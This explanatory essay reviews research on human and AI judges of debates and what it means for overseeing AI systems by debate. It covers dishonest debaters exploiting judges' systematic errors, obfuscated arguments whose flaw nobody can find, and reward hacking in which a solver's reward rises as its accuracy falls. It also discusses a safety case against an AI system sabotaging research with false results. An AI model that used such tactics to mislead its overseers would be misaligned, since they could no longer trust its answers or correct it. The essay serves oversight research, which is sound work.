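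It is well established that people judge an argument to be stronger when they already believe its claim. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, found this with single-sentence arguments, and Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found it among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration. Part of the cause seems to be uneven effort. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and look harder for ways to refute them. A debate judge who does this checks the debater they agree with less carefully. The opposing debater can supply some of the missing scrutiny, which may be why Rahman and colleagues' judges gained about as much from debate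 whether they held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Adding more judges is less likely to help if they all share the same mistaken belief.

### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

A judge could give an argument a low rating and still be moved by it. But a famous experiment seemed to show that people's views become more extreme when they see evidence for both sides. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 Stanford students, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't, with criticisms of each.

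Supporters of capital punishment thought the study that found a deterrent effect was better done than the other study, by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents thought the other study was better done, by 1.8 points. When asked how their views had changed, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

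Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, argue that the second finding doesn't show what it seems to, because every student read the same mixture of evidence and there was no other group to compare them with. They recruited 683 people with firm views and randomly assigned each person two studies, which both supported deterrence, both counted against it, or reached different conclusions. People who read two studies in favour believed in deterrence more afterwards than people who read two against, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The gap was nearly the same among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. People can change their minds about deterrence and still support or oppose executions for other reasons.

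One group of 118 people read one study on each side, exactly as the Stanford students had. Guess and Coppock (2020) show in an appendix that this group also preferred the study they agreed with and said they had become more extreme. So the old result replicates, but it rests on people's own accounts of how they changed. According to the appendix, no replication that measured attitudes before and after reading has found the two sides moving apart on average. A few individuals may still become more extreme, since Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call genuine polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

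People might respond differently when an argument challenges views that are central to their lives. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which political issue they cared about most and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against their position on it. (The Liu who ran the detective-story experiment below is a different person.) Ordinary counterarguments slightly weakened people's views or left them unchanged. Only vitriolic attacks made them more extreme. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports a similar result. An honest debater therefore has a practical reason to be polite when correcting a mistaken belief that a judge cherishes.

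Together, these experiments suggest that prior belief tends to weaken judges' response to evidence rather than reverse it. This is a smaller problem for debate than polarisation would be, but a judge who moves only one point on a seven-point scale may well end up on the wrong side of the midpoint.

### Presentation

Detective stories are useful for studying the effect of presentation on its own, because few people have a settled opinion about who stole a necklace in a short story. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 369 people each judged one AI debate, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used rhetorical devices. The published figures imply that people were right about 60% of the time when the true side used the devices, and about 43% of the time when the false side did.

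People were right in 190 of the 369 debates (51.5%), about the same as chance. The 72 people who read debates without any added rhetoric did no better, with 37 right. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so these results don't show whether the debates helped. The task was also unusually hard. The researchers chose as the false suspect the innocent character whom readers of the original puzzle had suspected most, and they included only debates in which an AI judge rated both sides as excellent debaters.

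A shift as large as 8.6 points would arise by chance only about one time in 500. Each story had versions with the devices on either side, so differences between stories largely cancel out. But none of the four types of change had a statistically significant effect when analysed alone. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, each based on fewer than 80 people, so the experiment can't show which devices work.

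Liu and colleagues also tested each debate on six AI models first, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the rhetorical devices and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rhetoric that has already worked on an AI judge, and rhetoric chosen without such a test would probably have less effect. This selection is still somewhat realistic, because a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works.

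A more serious limitation is that the other side's speeches stayed the same. If one debater reasoned badly or padded a weak case, the opponent never pointed it out, even though that is the opponent's job. The experiment therefore shows that people can be swayed by rhetoric that goes unanswered. An opponent who responded to it might remove some of the effect, or might fail to, as happens in courtrooms.

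The first speaker won 71% of the raw votes in debates without added rhetoric, 67% when only the first speaker used it, and 50% when only the second speaker did. The rhetoric appeared to help only the second speaker, perhaps because the first speaker already had an advantage.

### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without added rhetoric, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. An effect this large would matter more than all the rhetoric, but the design makes it hard to be sure that order was the cause. There were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the same gap could have appeared if the second pair were harder to judge.

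The table compares the people who explained their verdicts with the six AI models, which judged the versions without added rhetoric.

| Story | Who spoke first | People who were right | AI models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | True side | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | True side | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | False side | 51% | 5 of 6 |
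| The Missing Briefcase | False side | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The AI models didn't find the last two stories harder, which is some evidence of a real order effect in people, though weak because people and models may find different stories difficult. Accuracy also differed by 22 points between the last two stories, which had the same order, so the stories themselves clearly mattered a good deal. Running each story in both orders would settle whether order has an effect.

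An order effect would be consistent with mock trials, where presenting the same evidence in a different order changed how often people convicted. The first speaker can give the judge a complete story before the judge hears a rival one.

### What went with better judgment

After giving their verdicts, 242 people gave usable explanations for them. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Most of that gap comes from one story, so it doesn't show that judges should be told to look for physical evidence. In that story, the necklace case, a guest's pointed heels had left dents in the carpet. Of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence there, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback case, people who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%). Only three people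 mentioned physical evidence in the two stories that judges found hardest.

It is also unclear whether the explanation leads to the verdict or follows from it. Someone who has decided that the woman in heels is guilty will naturally mention the carpet, and someone who suspects the colonel will mention his large pockets. Even if looking for physical evidence does help, it helps only where that evidence points to the culprit, and a clever liar would choose cases or clues where it doesn't.

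People who noticed the slant were less influenced by it. The 88 who correctly said which side was more biased had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. But they answered after voting, and people who have just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased. Many were probably guessing, since people reported bias almost as often in debates with no added rhetoric (49%) as in debates with some (55%).

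Noticing the slant didn't make people more accurate either. Those who identified the biased side were right 52% of the time and the others 51%. The true side used the devices as often as the false side did, so discounting whoever used them lost as many right verdicts as it gained. Discounting would help only if liars used such devices more than honest debaters do.

People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others. Those who called themselves very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, against 58% for the least familiar. The 107 most confident people were wrong more often than right, which is a reason to be cautious about accepting only confident verdicts. That approach worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges could rely on genuine quotations. Without something similar, a judge may have no way to know when confidence is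 justified.

### Checklists, training and time

Trial judges make intuitive errors too, and legal scholars have proposed checklists that make them consider several factors before deciding. According to Liu and colleagues, such measures have reduced the variation between judges' decisions. This is useful, but more consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. For example, if a false argument would persuade seven judges in ten, a checklist that led all ten to accept it would reduce variation but increase errors.

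Scoring rubrics have a similar weakness, because a good debater with a false case will score highly on a rubric that measures good debating. In the detective debates, an AI judge checked quality using a competitive debating rubric that covers clarity, organisation, evidence, argument, responsiveness and conduct. Every side in all 68 debates scored at least 27 out of 30, even though half of the sides were accusing an innocent person and some were using deliberate fallacies. A person might have marked them more strictly. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. They haven't tested this, and its value would depend on whether judges can answer those questions better than the original one.

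Training in how to evaluate evidence has some indirect support. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, describes a study in which doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers judged arguments by their quality and internal consistency rather than by their own opinions. Years of scientific work may have taught them this, or people who already think this way may be more likely to become scientists. Shorter training is less promising. Instructions about eyewitness evidence sometimes made mock jurors more discerning and sometimes only more sceptical. In the detective debates, people who already knew about the rhetorical device being used followed it as often as anyone else, so learning the names of such devices may not be enough. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which general warnings and labels on AI-written content were not enough.

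Teaching judges the facts of a subject changes their views. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* reports an experiment in which 1,011 people could earn a modest reward for learning facts from both sides of the gun control debate. They learned facts that went against their opinions as well as facts that supported them, and their views became more moderate and were still more moderate a month later. Moderation would make a debate judge more accurate if the judge started out confidently wrong. But on a question with a right answer, it also draws people who already hold that answer away from it, much as false balance does.

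Balancing the speaking order is easy and keeps one answer from always having the advantage, but it won't improve the average verdict. If people really are right 63% of the time when the truth comes first and 41% when it comes second, alternating the order leaves them right about 52% of the time. Showing the same debate to different judges in different orders would be more useful. If the majority changes with the order, the arguments haven't settled the question, and someone should look at it again.

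Extra time to reflect may help less than expected. Participants in the detective experiment had to spend a minimum time on each speech, and the researchers excluded anyone who read too fast, but accuracy was still close to chance. Edwards and Smith's results suggest that people with strong beliefs would spend the extra time refuting the side they already reject. A specific question may help more. Brenner and colleagues removed most of the bias in students' judgments by asking them about the side they hadn't heard. A debate judge has already heard both sides, so the equivalent might be to ask the judge for the strongest objection to the answer they are about to choose, and whether the debater defending that answer has rebutted it.

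## Which human findings carry over to supervising AI by debate?

Most of the evidence on lay judges comes from debates between people. Debates between AI systems differ in several ways, some of which should make judges more accurate and others less accurate.

### Matched debaters with more skill

Human advocates often differ in ability, as the studies of randomly assigned lawyers showed. In an AI debate, both debaters can be copies of the same model, with the same knowledge and the same time to prepare. This should raise accuracy, because an honest debater would no longer lose just for being the weaker speaker. But copies also share blind spots. If a model overlooks the fact that an examiner's expectations can distort a test score, neither copy will mention it.

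More skilled debaters could make judges more or less accurate, since a debater who is better at finding flaws is probably also better at hiding them. So far the evidence is mildly encouraging. Khan and colleagues' AI judge was more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller improvement with stronger debaters across a wider range of tasks. Neither study tested debaters far more capable than any human advocate.

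### Quotations and chosen judges

Software-verified quotations should make judges more accurate when there is something to quote, such as a contract, a program or the records of an experiment. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence reverses its meaning, but the opponent can quote that sentence. There is less to quote when the question is whether a research plan will work.

Developers can also choose their judges, whereas a court must use the jurors it gets. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test for people judging debates about physics. They accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were careful but not experts. Screening should prevent many careless mistakes, but it is less likely to prevent mistakes that careful people also make. In the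 detective debates, people with debating experience were no more accurate than anyone else.

### Random and systematic error

A jury decides one case, but a developer could train a model on thousands of verdicts. The important question is then which kind of answer wins more often.

Suppose a model can answer each question either truthfully or with a tempting falsehood, and training strengthens whichever wins more debates. If the judge is right 60% of the time on every kind of question and errs at random, the truthful answer wins about 600 of 1,000 debates, and the chance that it wins fewer than half is less than one in a million. Training therefore pushes the model towards the truth on every kind of question, even though the judge is wrong 40% of the time.

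Judge B is always right, except on questions about statistics, where the judge always falls for the same fallacy. If a fifth of the questions are about statistics, judge B is right 80% of the time. But a model trained on judge B's verdicts learns to give false answers to the statistical questions, and more verdicts reinforce the habit. Judge B is therefore better than judge A for settling a single dispute but worse for training.

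A small average gain may therefore be enough for training, if the remaining errors are random. In Carro and colleagues' main comparison, people who had read a debate were right 57.6% of the time, close to judge A's rate. That average doesn't show whether people were right slightly more than half the time on every question, or nearly always right on some and nearly always wrong on others. Koriat's pairs of students got most of the misleading questions wrong, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn false answers, such as that Lima is west of Miami.

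Training also changes which arguments debaters use. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup* that honesty is the best strategy only if the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. Suppose an honest debater wins 70% of the time against nine kinds of false argument but only 40% against a tenth. In an experiment where liars used all ten equally often, the judge would be right 67% of the time. A liar trained to win would settle on the tenth, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 40%.

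Debaters trained to win can learn to exploit a judge's errors. The honest debater gets the same training and may learn to rebut arguments that exploit those errors, so training could make the judge's verdicts more or less accurate. Human studies can't settle which, because human debaters get far less practice against any one judge.

### OpenAI's trials with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues ran their trials at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage rather than just do a little better than a baseline.

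At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Sometimes the dishonest debater broke the problem down misleadingly, using claims that were each true. The honest debater did worse when forced to attack that account instead of presenting their own, which fits the evidence that jurors look for a complete story.

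The researchers then made the debates recursive. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one of those objections. The judge decided the whole debate on its final round. This format made it harder for debaters to change the subject but exposed a problem with ambiguous wording.

In one debate, an iceberg with a large air pocket floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does push aside more water, but the total pushed aside by the ice and the air pocket doesn't change, so nothing spills. "Displacement" could mean either amount. The dishonest debater could therefore say it meant the ice alone when the honest debater denied that displacement increased, and switch to the total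 when the honest debater denied that the water would spill. Explaining this switch to a judge in 250 characters was difficult and didn't work reliably.

The remedy was a form of cross-examination in which the honest debater could question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim, before the opponent had any information about which part the honest debater would attack. If the copy said "displacement" meant the ice alone, the honest debater could attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it said the air counted too, the honest debater could attack the claim that displacement increased. If different copies gave different answers, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction.

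The researchers could not copy a human witness, so they imitated a copy by replaying parts of a debate or calling in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds. Saving a copy of an AI debater would be easy. The judge's task is also easier than a juror's, because the judge only has to notice that two answers conflict, while cross-examination in court often leaves jurors to work out why a flaw in a study matters. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several examples, but that is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

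### Narrowing the question

Recursion is useful because a complete argument that a person could check may be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this can happen even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. A recursive debate follows a single path through the argument, down to a question that a person can answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can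 settle the debate by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

This reduces the dispute to a step the judge can check, and correct answers tended to win discussions under that condition. It also saves the judge time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can reach the right decision, even on complex problems, after inspecting very little of a debate's transcript. But that result doesn't cover how often people misread what they inspect. Narrow questions can also be hard, as when most people wrongly answer whether Lima is west of Miami.

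### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Recursion also depends on the honest debater knowing where to object. In the prime-counting example, Bob could count the primes in each half of the range, so he knew which half of Alice's claim was false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can locate the error.

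Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The number is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. After ten rounds of halving there are 1,024 ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. Bob has to guess, so Alice's claim about the range he picks is almost certainly true, and she wins the final round.

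A judge might suspect this particular argument because Alice defends her answer so oddly, but Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. The honest debater can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is correct. To side with the honest debater on the last step, the judge often has to be at least 99% sure of it. Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to ask, and Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident, which gives little reason to disagree.

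Better judges wouldn't solve this problem, because the debaters can't find the flaw either. The problem may also be common outside physics. Long experience can justify an expert in being 90% sure of an answer, even if the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate method that changes what happens when nobody can find the flaw. Alice (the prover) breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob (the estimator) estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches a question for a human judge. Alice gains only if she correctly identifies a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and she gains more for larger mistakes.

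In the factoring example, Bob no longer has to find the range that contains a factor. He can give each of the 1,024 ranges about a 0.2% chance of containing one and still maintain that at least one does. Alice doesn't know where the factors are, so she can't find a probability that is badly wrong, and she gains almost nothing. The rule works like a burden of proof on Alice, because she now loses if neither side can find an error.

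Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice if she divides each claim into only a few parts at a time. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that most studies support the drug is stable, because it fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. A chain of 100 steps is not stable, because if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, the chain always contains an error.

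Some correct arguments are unstable, and Alice will lose with them unless she can find a stable argument for the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a true answer is safer than approving a false one. The method's usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. The original definition of stability contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

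The theory also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every smaller question her argument raises, so she can't rely on a hunch she is unable to break down. The proof further assumes that the human judge answers the final question correctly. Prover-estimator debate may therefore prevent a liar from hiding a flaw, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that people consistently make about that final question.

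### What AI judges add

Researchers often replace the human judge with a weaker AI model because it can judge thousands of debates cheaply. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used AI judges on nine tasks. One of its comparisons addresses the objection that a single adviser is a poor baseline when researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. In that comparison, the adviser chose its own answer, and the judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Debate helped human judges in a similar way, mainly by protecting them from being misled.

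In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when an opponent helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. The table compares this with a version that had no critic. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

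| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

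Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge also checked less itself once a critic was present. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the critic's advantage, the judge's reduced checking or the judges' general ability explains the difference. One gain also shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions.

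In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two cases that illustrate the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given total size, but it accepted some impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. With a critic, the judge was told that a tree with three nodes needs a total of at least five, so a request for a total of three must fail. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero. The judge dismissed the objection, citing a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code.

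The second judge resembles the mock jurors who heard two experts disagree and trusted both less, without working out which was right. An AI system that knows far more than its human judge will easily be the better critic. It is much less certain that the judge will check what the critic points to, and this depends partly on whether it can be checked.

Unlike the verdicts of these judges, the verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* were used to train the debaters. A model learned to solve math problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as its reward from the judge kept rising. With a critic that trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training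 without a critic.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. The solver also recovered from instructions to give wrong answers, because correct solutions won more often. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's replies to keep the contest balanced, and mathematics is the most favourable subject for debate. The judge was also closely related to the models it judged, whereas a person might make quite different mistakes.

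### What the safety case assumes about people

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the system honest in all but a small share of cases, and the system must be used only for work in which a few errors can't cause a disaster. The sketch also assumes that debaters don't hold back good arguments during training and can't win with obfuscated ones.

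Human judgment enters at the end of each debate, when an AI model imitates the verdict a person would give. Buhl and colleagues assume that random mistakes will cancel out during training. They therefore need people to make few systematic mistakes on these final questions, and the imitation to add few of its own. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of their case to secure, and say nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

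The human evidence supports the assumption best where people can check the final step, as in Trouche and colleagues' reasoning problems. Human judges may well be reliable enough for debates about AI research if those debates end with something the judges can check, such as a version number or a line of arithmetic.

Human judges may not be reliable if debates end with a question about whether an experiment was sound. Questions about an examiner's expectations didn't help mock jurors see why those expectations mattered, and AI research has similar pitfalls. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions about values and expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in technical work. That is plausible, but the jurors' mistake was a failure of reasoning, which Buhl and colleagues accept will still occur. An AI company could use trained researchers as judges, and they should do better than jurors.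 However, hardly any of the human evidence is about trained researchers.

Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to measure the judges' errors. Existing trials mostly report average accuracy on whole debates, but the safety case depends on which kinds of final question people consistently get wrong, and on whether those error rates hold after the debaters have trained to win. Even then, success on questions with known answers might not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown.

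Another gap is that each judge sees only one path through the argument, so a liar could use a word in one sense on one path and in a different sense on another, much as in the iceberg example. Cross-examination is meant to catch this, but prover-estimator debate has no such check. Buhl and colleagues hope that future methods will combine the two. They also suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge, but someone would have to know which claims those are.

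In the sketch's final safeguard, a finished research paper goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them. Repeating the debate helps judges catch a flaw they miss at random, but not one they always miss. If they miss a flaw at random 20% of the time, the chance that it survives five debates is about one in 3,000.
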